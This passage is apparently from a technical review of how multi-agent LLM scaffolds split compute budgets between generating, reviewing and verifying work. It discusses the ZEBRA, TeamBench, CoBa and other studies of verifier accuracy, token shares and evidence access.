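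When GPT-4o divided the budget itself, it gave the review-and-revision phase between 46% and 51%, whatever the difficulty or the size of the budget. The solver varied this share much more. At half budget, the sum version gave the phase 61% on medium and hard problems and 31% on easy ones, while the product version gave it 66% and 45%. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen cut the budget for easy problems to 30%, these shares dropped to 11% for the sum version and 19% for the product version, while GPT-4o still gave 47%. The sum version scored 0.927 there against GPT-4o's 0.912, and the product version roughly tied with GPT-4o.

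So consistently giving review about half the budget probably starved it on the harder problems and gave it too much on the easy ones when the budget was very tight. This isn't certain, because the other three phases' shares changed at the same time.

### A good fixed share

Further comparisons at half budget help separate the size of the review share from the ability to adapt it. The shares in this table are averages over all 150 problems:

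| Allocator | Share for review and revision | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Four equal shares | 25% | 0.488 |
| GPT-4o's own division | 49% | 0.504 |
| ZEBRA's average shares, the same for every problem | 51% | 0.505 |
| ZEBRA, sum | 51%, varying by problem | 0.526 |
| Shares the phases used when unlimited | 71% | 0.529 |
| ZEBRA, product | 59%, varying by problem | 0.540 |
| No budget limit | not fixed | 0.572 |

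Fixing the shares at the sum version's average removed its whole advantage over GPT-4o's division, so the sum version's gain came from varying the shares between problems. But a fixed rule that gave review 71% of the money did as well as the sum version, without needing a model call to set the division. Only the product version did better, and the difference was barely significant ($p=0.049$). The fixed rule's main drawback is that a developer must first measure a batch of unlimited runs and repeat the measurements for each new scaffold.

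GPT-4o also did badly when it had the right information. Given the same estimated curves as the solver, it scored 0.498, and asking it to reason step by step before dividing the budget didn't help. It did badly partly because it gave some phases more budget than they could use. The phase that breaks the plan into subtasks used 40% of its allowance and the implementation phase used 55%, and together they left 18% of the whole budget idle. The review-and-revision phase used 84% of its allowance. A phase's share of the allocation can therefore differ considerably from its share of the budget actually used.

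### Why review took most of the money

A phase can deserve a large share of the budget without being especially important. In one task from the same experiments, the goal was to find the longest unbroken row of golden trophies after swapping at most two trophies. In one run, GPT-4o rated refinement the least critical phase, at 0.6, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 for the other three. The solver still gave refinement 72% of the budget. By the estimated curves, that share would supply only about 18% of the total quality.

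Refinement approaches its ceiling slowly because GPT-4o costs about 17 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, while the cheaper phases nearly reach theirs for a fraction of a cent. With the same curves and a budget below about a third of a cent, instead of the actual 1.8 cents, the solver would allocate nothing to refinement. The first money spent on refinement has a lower return than in any other phase, but once the other phases are near their ceilings, only additional spending on refinement still helps much.

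The price also makes the amount of review look larger than it is. At these prices, the review phase accounts for 61% of the spending but only about 8% of the tokens, assuming every phase has the same mix of input and output. The phase includes rewriting the code as well as looking for errors, so only part of it is checking.

The example also exposes a weakness in the smooth curves. GPT-4o's own division gave refinement about 0.9 cents on average, while the solver gave it 1.3 cents. With the smaller amount, the model could find the bug but often ran out of money while writing the corrected function. The truncated versions passed 7 to 19 of the 182 tests, far fewer than the code they were meant to improve, so the scaffold kept the earlier version. With 1.3 cents, the model could finish the revision. The product version succeeded in 9 of 15 runs, and GPT-4o's division in 3 of 15. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen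 chose this task because the solver did well on it, so the gap is larger than usual, but the same problem could plausibly occur wherever a check leads to a repair.

An unfinished repair is worthless, so the first part of this phase's budget achieves little and the last part achieves a lot. The equal-returns rule assumes the opposite. Unreliable verifiers had the same problem, since one report was worthless and two were useful. In such cases, shifting a little of the budget to the starved component may produce no improvement, and an allocator that tries only small changes will leave it starved. The allocator has to compare whole divisions of the budget, including some far from the current one.

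### The question-answering test

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen repeated the comparison on 114 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. This scaffold answers the question directly, researches it by answering smaller questions, and then combines the two in a synthesis. The synthesis keeps the direct answer unless the research contradicts it, so it works partly as a check.

GPT-4o-mini divided the budget here, giving 67% to the direct answer, 21% to research and 11% to the synthesis. This division kept 82.9% of the unconstrained score. The solver's sum version gave them 31%, 39% and 30%, and kept 92.4%. Equal shares kept 92.3%, so on this task the gain came entirely from avoiding a lopsided division. Research's share grew almost as much as the synthesis's, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss came from starving the final check.

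In both experiments the prompted model divided its budget poorly, but the direction of the error depended on the task. On easy coding problems with tight budgets, it gave too much to checking and repair, so it didn't show a general bias against checking.

### How far the ZEBRA results reach

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in versions from 2024, did the work. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen also tried two newer open models, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the allocator. The solver still beat direct division with each of them on 60 of the coding problems, but the older models still wrote and reviewed the code. A stronger worker leaves fewer errors for a reviewer to find, which lowers the value of review, while a stronger reviewer raises it. So the 60–66% share doesn't show how a current scaffold should divide its money. The curves also treat each phase's contribution separately, so they can't represent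 how the value of a check depends on the quality of the draft.

The scoring made revision look safer than it would be in practice. The experimenters used the hidden tests to pick the best version of the code from each run, so a harmful revision could never lower the score. An agent without those tests has no such protection. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen scored the last valid version instead, all the scores at half budget dropped, to 0.488 for the sum, 0.484 for the product and 0.458 for GPT-4o's division. The solver kept its lead, so the selection does not explain its advantage, but it does affect how much review seems to be worth.

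The main results also leave out the cost of the allocation itself. The GPT-4o call that estimated the curves added a cost equal to about a third of the half-size coding budget, on top of that budget. With that included, the product version still led on coding by 0.014 at 80% of the usual budget. Its lead on the questions at half budget was no longer significant, because the call left too little money for the division to matter.

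### Reading the shares of running systems

Most published breakdowns of token use report only shares, without estimating marginal returns. The 59.4% of tokens that went to code review in ChatDev is one such share. ChatDev's agents decide which phases to run, and they ran the testing phase, which runs the finished program to find bugs, in only 12 of the 30 tasks that Salim and Khatoonabadi studied. Testing used an average of 10.3% of the tokens in those 12 tasks. In the other 18, code review took much of the budget and testing got none.

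About half of the review tokens were input, such as code resent from one agent to the other. Salim and Khatoonabadi did not examine how token use relates to failures, so we can't tell from their figures whether a round of testing would have been more useful than another round of review. They also studied only one framework and one model, and review may not take the largest share of tokens in others.

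*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares seven frameworks running the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. In AgentOrchestra, which has several specialised agents, the planning agent used about two thirds of the tokens whether the job was writing software, finding security flaws or repairing bugs. Most single-agent frameworks used the bulk of theirs on editing files and executing commands. OpenHands, for example, used 56.2% on execution when it repaired bugs. Execution includes both running tests and setting up the software, and the breakdown gives no separate figure for checking. *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026) doesn't separate out checking either. It reports that 46–56% of tokens went to "node execution" and 17–25% to the orchestrator's routing.

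Yin and colleagues also counted each framework's attempts to correct its own work. In a test on 300 bug repairs, corrections made up 45% of the steps taken by AgentOrchestra, a multi-agent framework, and it fixed 3% of the bugs. Corrections made up under 2% of steps for OWL, also a multi-agent framework, which fixed 10%, and 15% for SWE-agent, a single agent, which fixed 53%. The two multi-agent frameworks did badly largely because they lacked a tool for writing correctly formatted patches. More correction could not make up for the missing tool, and the problem could not have been identified from the correction rates alone.

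*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 software issues. Validation made up 16.6% of the rounds, where a round is one model response and the tool use that followed. A separate closing phase made up another 9.5% and included some final checks, so counting some or all of it as checking could raise the share to as much as 26%.

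Their comparison of repeated runs also gives a reason not to treat heavy spending as a sign of care. Across eight models, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run on an issue to the next cheapest, then levelled off. The expensive runs viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. An agent that keeps going back over its work may be stuck, in which case a high share of checking is a symptom of being stuck.

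The lowest figures come from *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026), a study of Claude Code in which testing and debugging produced 1.3% of the output tokens and verification 0.8%. Output tokens exclude the test results that the model reads. The classification also assigns each turn to a single activity, and a turn that both edits code and runs tests counts as editing. The same method put planning at 0.0%, which the study attributes to the classification.

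| Scaffold | What the researchers counted | Category closest to checking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | All tokens | Code review, including repairs | 59.4% |
| OpenHands with DeepSeek-V3.1 | Tokens, by type of action | Executing commands, including tests | 56.2% |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rounds | Validation | 16.6% |
| Claude Code | Output tokens | Testing and verification | 2.1% |

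Most of this range could come from differences in what the researchers counted. A more useful breakdown would separate finding errors from fixing them. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) does this by counting the critic's output separately and counting revisions as part of the output of the agent that makes them.

Even a check's exact share of the budget doesn't show whether it has enough tokens, because an inefficient check can need either a larger or a smaller share than an efficient one. Suppose the check in the two-component example needed twice as many tokens for the same benefit, so that $b$ fell from 1 to 0.5. With a budget of 1.5, its best share would fall from 27% to 14%, because the tokens would do more good in the worker. With a budget of 6, its best share would rise from 57% to 63%. The original check would be starved at 50% of that larger budget, although an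 observer who saw only the shares might think it had plenty of tokens.

To find out whether a checker is starved, a developer has to change its budget while holding the total fixed, then measure the finished work. This takes many runs because agents' results vary widely. In the ZEBRA experiments, the product version beat GPT-4o's own division by 0.036 at half budget, measured over 2,250 runs of each. The measurement must also detect the errors the checker is meant to catch, or a starved checker will seem to have enough.

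## What checking is worth in measured systems

Researchers have most often compared ways of dividing a compute budget on problems with one correct answer, such as competition mathematics, where a program can easily grade thousands of attempts. On these problems, a system can use extra compute either to make more attempts or to check the ones it already has.

Majority voting uses all the compute for attempts. The model solves the problem many times, and the system submits the most common answer. In best-of-n selection, the model makes n attempts, a verifier scores each one, and the system submits the attempt with the highest score. Some systems use a generative verifier, a language model that reasons in writing about an attempt before answering yes or no. It can judge the same attempt several times and average the verdicts, so the system has to set how many checks to run as well as how many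 attempts to make.

### Solving again or checking again

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared majority voting with generative verification at equal compute. If one check takes $\lambda$ times as many tokens as one solution, then $S$ solutions with $V$ checks each take

$$C(S,V)=S(1+\lambda V)$$

units of compute, where one unit is enough for one solution. The main experiment used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 128 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions. Singhi and colleagues trained a copy of the same model as the verifier, using checks written by GPT-4o, and allowed each check twice as many tokens as a solution.

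With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched majority voting using a quarter as many solutions, but each solution took 65 units of compute instead of one. At equal compute, majority voting scored higher at the lower budgets. The verifier needed eight times as much compute to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to beat its best score by 3.8%.

Majority voting stopped improving after about 128 solutions, so checks were worth running only if compute was left over at that point. They helped most on hard problems, where the correct answer may appear in only a few attempts and lose the vote. On AIME 2024, a more difficult competition, checking almost doubled the best score from voting but used 256 times as much compute. Checking needed less extra compute with some stronger models. With QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, it needed four times as much compute as voting to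 match voting's score on AIME 2025 and 16 times as much to gain 2.5%.

Singhi and colleagues also estimated how best to divide a compute budget $C$ between generating solutions and checking them. The ideal number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the ideal number of checks per solution as $C^{0.39}$, so with ten times the compute, a system should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often. Checking's share of the compute therefore rises with the budget, even though the researchers describe the result as scaling solutions faster than checks. Checking takes 89% of the compute at four checks per solution and 95% at ten, both well above code review's share in ChatDev.

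Training the verifier mattered too. The trained version reached the same accuracy as a merely prompted one with up to 16 times less compute.

### Checking less often, or only some answers

A verifier can also judge a solution while the model is still writing it, so the system can abandon weak attempts early. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, varied how many steps the model wrote between checks. Checking after every step is called beam search, and checking only the finished solution is called best-of-n.

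The best interval between checks depended on the model writing the solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, reached about 88% on MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) with a check every third step. With a check after every step, it used about four times as much compute to reach 87.5%. Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker general model, did best on the same problems with a check after every step. The verifier's scores often barely changed between nearby steps, which meant that many checks added no new information.

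A 7-billion-parameter verifier checking every second step did better than a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier checking every step when the budget was large, but worse when it was small. If an allocator replaced frequent small checks with fewer large ones, an observer who only counted checks would think it was cutting back on checking.

*CoBa* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by adapting its use of compute to each problem. The system starts with two attempts, which a small model, Qwen3-8B, scores. It stops sampling if at least 60% of the attempts agree and the score is at least 0.7. Otherwise it makes another attempt, up to eight in the strongest setting. The larger Qwen3-14B then checks the four most promising attempts, and the system chooses a final answer by combining the verifiers' scores with how often each answer appeared.

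The comparison covered five sets of mathematics and logic problems, with Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning as the solvers. Compute here means tokens multiplied by model size in billions of parameters.

| Method | Accuracy | Compute per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 75.72% | 94,400 |
| CoBa, middle setting | 82.92% | 392,400 |
| Early stopping | 83.50% | 333,100 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 84.53% | 767,600 |
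| CoBa, strongest setting | 85.13% | 629,900 |
| Judging nearly every attempt | 85.20% | 1,236,700 |
| Majority vote of 16 | 85.12% | 1,533,300 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that CoBa used 58.9% less compute than a vote of 16, but that baseline was wasteful. A vote of eight was statistically indistinguishable from CoBa and used only 22% more compute. An early-stopping rule beat CoBa's middle setting with less compute. The saving therefore seems to come more from deciding when to stop than from directing the stronger verifier. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) applies selective checking to the individual actions of a coding agent.

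CoBa's routing rule was written by hand. When Zhou and colleagues trained a small neural network to do the routing instead, it almost always submitted the first attempt on problem sets it had not trained on. It gave almost nothing to either checking or additional attempts, which looks like a failure to learn from limited data rather than a particular bias against the verifier.

### How verifier accuracy limits the return

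Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, measured the effect of verifier errors directly. OLMo-2 1B, a very small model, answered 512 school arithmetic questions 32 times each, and a grader that knew the right answers judged every attempt. Hou reversed a random fraction of the grader's verdicts, then used the verdicts to choose among the 32 answers to each question.

| How the system chose | Score |
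|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 0.209 |
| Majority vote | 0.455 |
| Best of 32, perfect verifier | 0.772 |
| Best of 32, 10% of verdicts reversed | 0.531 |
| Best of 32, 30% reversed | 0.287 |
| Best of 32, 50% reversed | 0.211 |
| Best of 32, checking only the answer's format | 0.213 |

The perfect verifier's score of 0.772 is the fraction of questions with at least one correct answer among the 32. A verifier that is right 90% of the time loses almost a third of that score, because wrong answers usually outnumber right ones. Suppose only one of the 32 answers is correct. With 10% of verdicts reversed, the verifier will approve about three wrong answers along with the right one, so a random choice among the approved answers succeeds about 27% of the time. With 30% of verdicts reversed, the success rate drops to about 7%.

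The verifier with a 30% error rate did much worse than an ordinary vote, even though its verdicts used no resources in this experiment. A system choosing between the two should therefore use the vote, however few resources the verifier needs, although it might still gain by combining the verdicts with the vote, as CoBa does.

Hou also used the faulty verdicts as a training reward. Random errors did much less damage there. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement from accurate verdicts, while selection kept 57%. If $\eta$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\epsilon$ is the fraction reversed, the expected reward is

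$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid\eta]=(1-2\epsilon)\,\eta+\epsilon$$

Correct answers still earn more on average, and the training method removes the shrinkage by rescaling rewards within each group of answers. Training on the format check, however, kept only 30% and 16% of the improvement, because the model learned to produce well-formatted answers. So a check too noisy for choosing between answers can still be useful for training if its errors are random.

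Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for how verifier errors limit repeated attempts. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is correct, $\tau$ the chance that the verifier approves a correct attempt and $f$ the chance that it approves a wrong one. Each attempt is both correct and approved with probability $a=\tau p$, and approved at all with probability $s=a+f(1-p)$. If the system submits a random approved attempt out of $N$, it succeeds with probability

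$$S_N=\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier approves something, and $a/s$ is the chance that an approved attempt is correct. More attempts can raise the first to 1, but they can't change the second. For a model that is right 30% of the time and a verifier that approves 90% of correct attempts, the formula gives:

| Attempts | 20% false accepts | 10% false accepts | Perfect verifier |
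|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Halving the verifier's false accepts helps about as much as going from four attempts to eight. After eight, more attempts add almost nothing unless the verifier improves. With only one attempt, checking lowers the score, because rejecting a correct answer loses it and there is no second attempt to replace a wrong one.

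The last effect appears in real data. Iyengar combined published runs of a 32-billion-parameter coding agent on SWE-bench Verified with a language model's estimates of whether each patch was correct. When the agent had only one attempt, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's planner, which learns from a small sample of graded runs, therefore used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. The same check could be worthwhile even with one attempt if a wrong patch does more harm than no patch.

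### TeamBench: planner, worker and verifier

In agents that repair software, verifiers can send work back as well as choose among answers, so a mistaken objection can spoil something that was correct. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of separate components on 851 task templates covering jobs such as fixing bugs, patching security flaws and repairing data pipelines. A script grades each submission, giving a partial score for the checks it satisfies and a pass only if it satisfies all of them.

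Most multi-agent scaffolds assign roles through prompts, so an agent told to verify may start editing the code. TeamBench prevents this with operating-system permissions. Each role runs in its own container, an isolated environment that holds only the files and tools the role may use. The planner reads the full requirements but can't edit files or run commands. The worker can do both, but sees only a short brief and the planner's messages. The verifier reads the requirements, the finished files and the worker's logs, then writes the verdict. It can't run commands, so it depends on the worker for test results.

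Kim and colleagues compared five arrangements. These are the percentages of 90 tasks that three of the 13 models on the leaderboard passed:

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with full access | 35.6 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| One agent without the full requirements | 33.3 | 35.6 | 18.9 |
| Team without a planner | 35.6 | 23.3 | 14.4 |
| Team without a verifier | 33.3 | 34.4 | 27.8 |
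| Full team | 37.8 | 27.8 | 25.6 |

In a larger comparison on 155 tasks, all with Gemini-3 Flash, removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points, and adding the planner raised it by 2.4. The full team beat a single agent by only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

The 5.5-point figure doesn't hold for every model on the leaderboard. Opus 4.7 passed 34 tasks with the verifier and 30 without it, while GPT-5.4 passed 25 with it and 31 without. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Some scores also look unreliable, since GPT-5.4 could hardly be three times better at a task when it can't see the full requirements.

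One likely cause is the sign-off file that TeamBench expects at the end of a run. *Global Coherence* (2026), which reanalyses published TeamBench runs by six models on 28 tasks, attributes most of the gap between teams and single agents to sign-offs that the single agents never wrote. When those runs were counted as passes, the pass rate rose from 15.9% to 31.1% for single agents and from 35.4% to 36.0% for teams, and the difference was no longer significant. In the same data, removing the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11–12 points, the opposite of the result with Gemini-3 Flash. A team without a verifier has no agent to write the sign-off, so missing sign-offs may account for part of this drop. The full team also had more compute.

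### What the verifiers approved

To measure the verifiers, Kim and colleagues tried every assignment of three small models to the three roles, on 25 tasks with three repetitions. Of the 2,025 runs, 1,083 produced a verdict that they could compare with the grader's. Verifiers approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed. If the 942 runs without a verdict are counted as failed work that the verifier did not approve, the figure is 22.3%. On a subset of tasks that passed additional quality checks, it was 38.7%.

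| Verifier | Approved, of passing work | Approved, of failing work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 97% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 81% | 77% |
| All three | 93% | 49% |

Gemini-3 Flash approved good and bad work at nearly the same rate, so its approval raised the chance that a submission was correct only from 43% to 45%. It was also the verifier in the 155-task ablation, where removing the verifier raised the score by 5.5 points. GPT-5.4 Mini's verdicts were much more informative, and its rejections were almost always right. The 5.5-point gain therefore came from removing a particularly poor verifier, and a team with a better one might have lost points by removing it.

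Kim and colleagues found three recurring patterns among the 384 false accepts. Some verifiers approved without looking at the worker's evidence, most often Haiku 4.5. Others repeated the worker's claim that the job was done without comparing it with the requirements, most often Gemini-3 Flash. In the third pattern, the verifier tried to edit the code instead of judging it.

Permissions made this last pattern rarer. In a separate comparison, verifiers restrained only by a prompt attempted 256 code edits, compared with 72 when the operating system enforced the roles. The pass rates were 42.7% with prompts alone and 40.5% with enforcement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A token count for a prompt-only verifier may therefore include many tokens spent on the worker's job.

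### Hard tasks, easy tasks and lost requirements

The full team and a single agent differed by 0.5 points on average, but the difference varied widely between tasks. On the fifth of tasks where the single agent scored lowest, the team did 15.7 points better, and on the next fifth it did 8.8 points better. On the remaining three fifths, it did 6.8 to 10.1 points worse.

Some of this pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. When a single agent does unusually badly or well on a task in one run, its next run will tend to be closer to its average. Sorting tasks by the single agent's score and then subtracting that same score builds this regression to the mean into the result. Using a separate set of single-agent runs only for the sorting would remove it.

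Individual runs show both effects. One task was a broken build involving three programming languages, and the correct file layout appeared only in the full requirements. A single agent with full access scored 0.45 after using most of its turns on the wrong part of the build. The team scored 1.00. Its planner relayed the layout, and its verifier rejected two attempts that broke the build.

On a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, the team without a verifier scored 0.33 and the full team scored 0.25. The verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the worker broke one of the original tests while adding it.

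Requirements also get lost between the planner and the worker. In 792 runs on 15 tasks, Kim and colleagues tracked terms that were essential to the requirements. The planner's messages contained 79% of them, but only 24% appeared in the worker's commands and their results. On average, the worker kept 21% of the essential terms that the planner had sent. A worker can follow an instruction without repeating its wording, so the true loss is smaller. Still, a verifier with access to the requirements could in principle catch omissions that a worker can't catch by rereading its own output against a brief.

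### Two explanations for poor verifiers

One interpretation of these results is that poor verifiers should get small budgets. An allocator that detected Gemini-3 Flash approving nearly everything would be right to move the verifier's tokens to the worker.

The other explanation is that the verifiers did poorly because they spent too little effort or had too little evidence or training. TeamBench gives this some support. Its verifiers could not run the code, and some of the missing verdicts came from runs that timed out or ended before the verifier's turn. Human verifiers with the same permissions also approved too much. In 11 sessions with three-person teams, they approved every submission, although no submission passed the full grader. The regrading could not reproduce every test, so a few submissions may have been correct. The teams named time pressure as the most common problem.

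Some verifiers approved without opening the worker's logs, even though the logs were available. Giving a verifier more tokens would not by itself help if it stops after one line.

The verifier's average performance can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because it doesn't show how much another unit of budget would improve the work. A suitable experiment would keep TeamBench's tasks, worker and total budget fixed, vary the verifier's token allowance, ability to run the code and training in every combination, and grade the finished work. If the added resources improved the work more than they would have if given to the worker, the verifier had too few resources.

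The combinations matter for the same reason as with pairs of unreliable reports. A verifier may need both permission to run tests and enough tokens to read the results before either helps.

### Experiments that changed the verifier's budget

Several studies from 2026 ran part of this experiment by varying how much a verifier could compute. Iyengar varied the number of judges that voted on each answer, using answers from Llama-3.1-70B and a pool of eight language-model judges. Going from one judge to nine changed the MATH-500 score by −0.3 to +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same increase added 1.2 points with four candidate answers per question and 4.8 points with 64.

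The difference came from which wrong answers the judges approved. If $T_k$ and $F_k$ are the chances that a majority of $k$ judges approves a correct and a wrong answer, more judges lower the best achievable score when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were approved by at least six of the eight judges, so the majority confirmed the mistake. Nine judges approved 5.2% more wrong answers than one judge, and only 2.6% more correct ones. On GPQA, nine judges approved 25% fewer wrong answers than one judge, and 7% more correct ones.

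Even on GPQA, always using nine judges scored an average of 3.84 points below the best division between judging and solving at each budget, when each judgment counted as much against the budget as a new attempt. Always using one judge scored 2.58 points below. At some budgets, each fixed rule left too little for either judging or solving.

Other studies let a single judge reason more, with mixed results. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether judges notice information missing from clinical notes. Raising reasoning effort from none to high, with the judge and prompt unchanged, improved the score from 0.546 to 0.669 on 151 test pairs. With the best handwritten prompt, which already scored 0.635 without reasoning, the gain was only 0.013, too small to distinguish from zero. The benefit of extra reasoning therefore depended on the prompt, and testing only one of these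 prompts would have given the wrong conclusion about the other.

*More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) found no detectable change in how well GPT-5.6 Sol distinguished good actions from bad ones between its lowest and highest effort settings. The two sets of runs were 13 days apart, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between.

Extra effort can make a verifier worse. In *VerifierBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to serve as verifiers. On tasks involving tool calls, programs written at high effort correctly accepted 63 cases that the low-effort programs had rejected, but they also introduced 128 new false accepts and corrected only three of the low-effort programs' false accepts. The extra effort, which went into writing the verifiers rather than judging each case, made them more lenient.

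The results are more consistent when the budget goes to a different kind of checking. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared repeated votes, from one to 64 per solution, with a procedure that divides a solution into parts, proposes specific errors and tests each proposal. With the same limit on rejecting correct solutions, the procedure caught at least as many wrong ones as voting did at every budget shown, from 30,000 tokens per solution upwards.

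*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports a similar gain in checking whether computer-generated web tasks can be completed. A coordinated group of verifiers raised the share of feasible tasks to 87.4%, from 70.4% with a single verifier, using nearly the same number of tokens. More evidence also improved checking in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), where OpenAI's code reviewer did much better with access to the whole repository than with only the changed lines.

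Both explanations are therefore right about some verifiers. An allocator should stop using tokens to collect more votes from judges that share a blind spot. But giving the same judges more tokens could be worthwhile if they used them to run the code or look for specific errors. An allocator that can adjust only the number of tokens would get little benefit from the extra votes and never try these other checks.

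### What stronger models change

Most of the measurements above come from small or older models, and the same check adds less when the worker is better. Suppose a verifier approves 95% of correct work and 50% of wrong work, roughly the average in TeamBench. For a worker that is right 30% of the time, the check raises accuracy to about 45% among approved work, but for one that is right 90% of the time, it raises accuracy only to about 94%. On tasks where one remaining error could do serious damage, those 4 points may still matter a lot.

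The errors that stronger models still make can also be harder to catch. On short programming problems, Iyengar found that basic tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. With learned scoring models, adjusting the pass mark for each worker removed a similar effect, but a fixed set of tests has no pass mark to adjust.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) write in *SETS* that newer models are also much better than earlier ones at checking and correcting their own work. Their method, which combines repeated attempts with self-checking, correction and a final vote, beat the alternatives by up to 10.9% on planning, reasoning, mathematics and coding problems. The results come from models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are also from an earlier generation.

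A developer who replaces the worker therefore has to measure the verifier again. The old budget split may give too much to a check that now finds few errors, or too little to one that has to catch errors it was never tested on.

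## Context and tool calls as scarce resources

A developer can price tokens, searches and test runs, and an allocator can then move money between components. Context and tool calls are harder to reallocate this way. Text in a context window takes up room and competes for the model's attention, so a component can perform worse when given more of it. A tool call brings in facts the model doesn't have and that extra thinking can't supply.

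In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) measured how much tool calls improve accuracy by asking four models for simple facts, such as the publication years of books and the growth rates of economies. Without tools, the models got 53% of the older facts right, but only 1% of those too recent to be in their training data. With web search, a single agent got 77% of the older facts and 75% of the recent ones right.

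### Starvation of evidence

A verifier can have plenty of tokens and still lack the facts its verdict depends on. It may see only a summary of the worker's actions, or be unable to run the program it is judging. It is starved of evidence if supplying those facts would improve the finished work more than other uses of the same resources, and counting its tokens would not reveal this.

In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested what verifiers lose when a scaffold hides part of a run. They took about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks and showed each one in three ways: in full, with part of the record hidden, and with that part restored. Each case's run and correct verdict stayed the same in all three versions. Seven models served as verifiers.

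| What the scaffold hid | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| The separate operations inside a combined action | 31.0% |
| A subagent's work, leaving only its result | 30.9% |
| Earlier history, leaving the latest steps | 20.3% |

A verdict counted as lost if it was right with the full record but wrong or missing without it. Restoring the record recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had stayed right without it.

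The net loss is probably smaller than these figures, because they leave out any verdicts that changed from wrong to right. The history test also replaced the earlier steps with a bare marker, so replacing them with a good summary might do less harm.

When evidence was missing, verifiers that judged directly tended to give wrong verdicts, while those that first had to identify their evidence more often gave no verdict. Giving no verdict is safer if the scaffold then supplies the missing record. The verifier prompt in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* requires the verifier to run the finished product instead of reading it, and to report "unverified", with the reason, if it can't run the decisive check. A scaffold that treats everything except a rejection as approval would turn that report into a false accept.

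Sometimes the evidence is somewhere the verifier doesn't normally check. In one case from *VeriCUA* (2026), a user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two verifiers approved the run, but a third that could read the machine's media store found the extra clips. In another case, the same two verifiers rejected a correct run because only the app's database showed that it had worked. Many actions, such as consulting a required source, leave no trace in the final result, so *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) scores what a personal assistant did separately from what it produced.

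### Judging a design or its execution

Lin, Yang and Qin (2026), in *MAS-Loop*, measured how much evidence helps and how many tokens it uses. Their system trains an orchestrator to design a team of agents for each task, and a second model to repair the design based on how it ran. Training produced thousands of pairs of designs with known scores, which they used to train a judge.

In the test, the judge chose among 16 designs for each question, and the system submitted the chosen team's answer. One version of the judge received only the question and the design, while another also received a record of the team at work. The questions came from HotpotQA and from BrowseComp-Plus, a harder set of research questions that the judge had not trained on.

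| How the system chose | HotpotQA | BrowseComp-Plus | Judge's tokens, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator alone | 53.0% | 7.7% | none |
| Majority vote | 55.5% | 11.9% | none |
| Trained judge, design only | 57.5% | 11.3% | 2.3 and 3.2 |
| Trained judge, with execution | 60.0% | 22.6% | 8.9 and 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, design only | 51.5% | 14.9% | 2.5 and 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with execution | 60.0% | 20.8% | 8.9 and 12.5 |
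| Perfect choice | 77.0% | 26.8% | none |

The trained judge's score on BrowseComp-Plus doubled when it could see the execution, which took about four times as many tokens. The judge achieved 78% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought. Its gain on HotpotQA was only 2.5 points. All the HotpotQA scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test of 200 questions, so the gain may amount to five questions.

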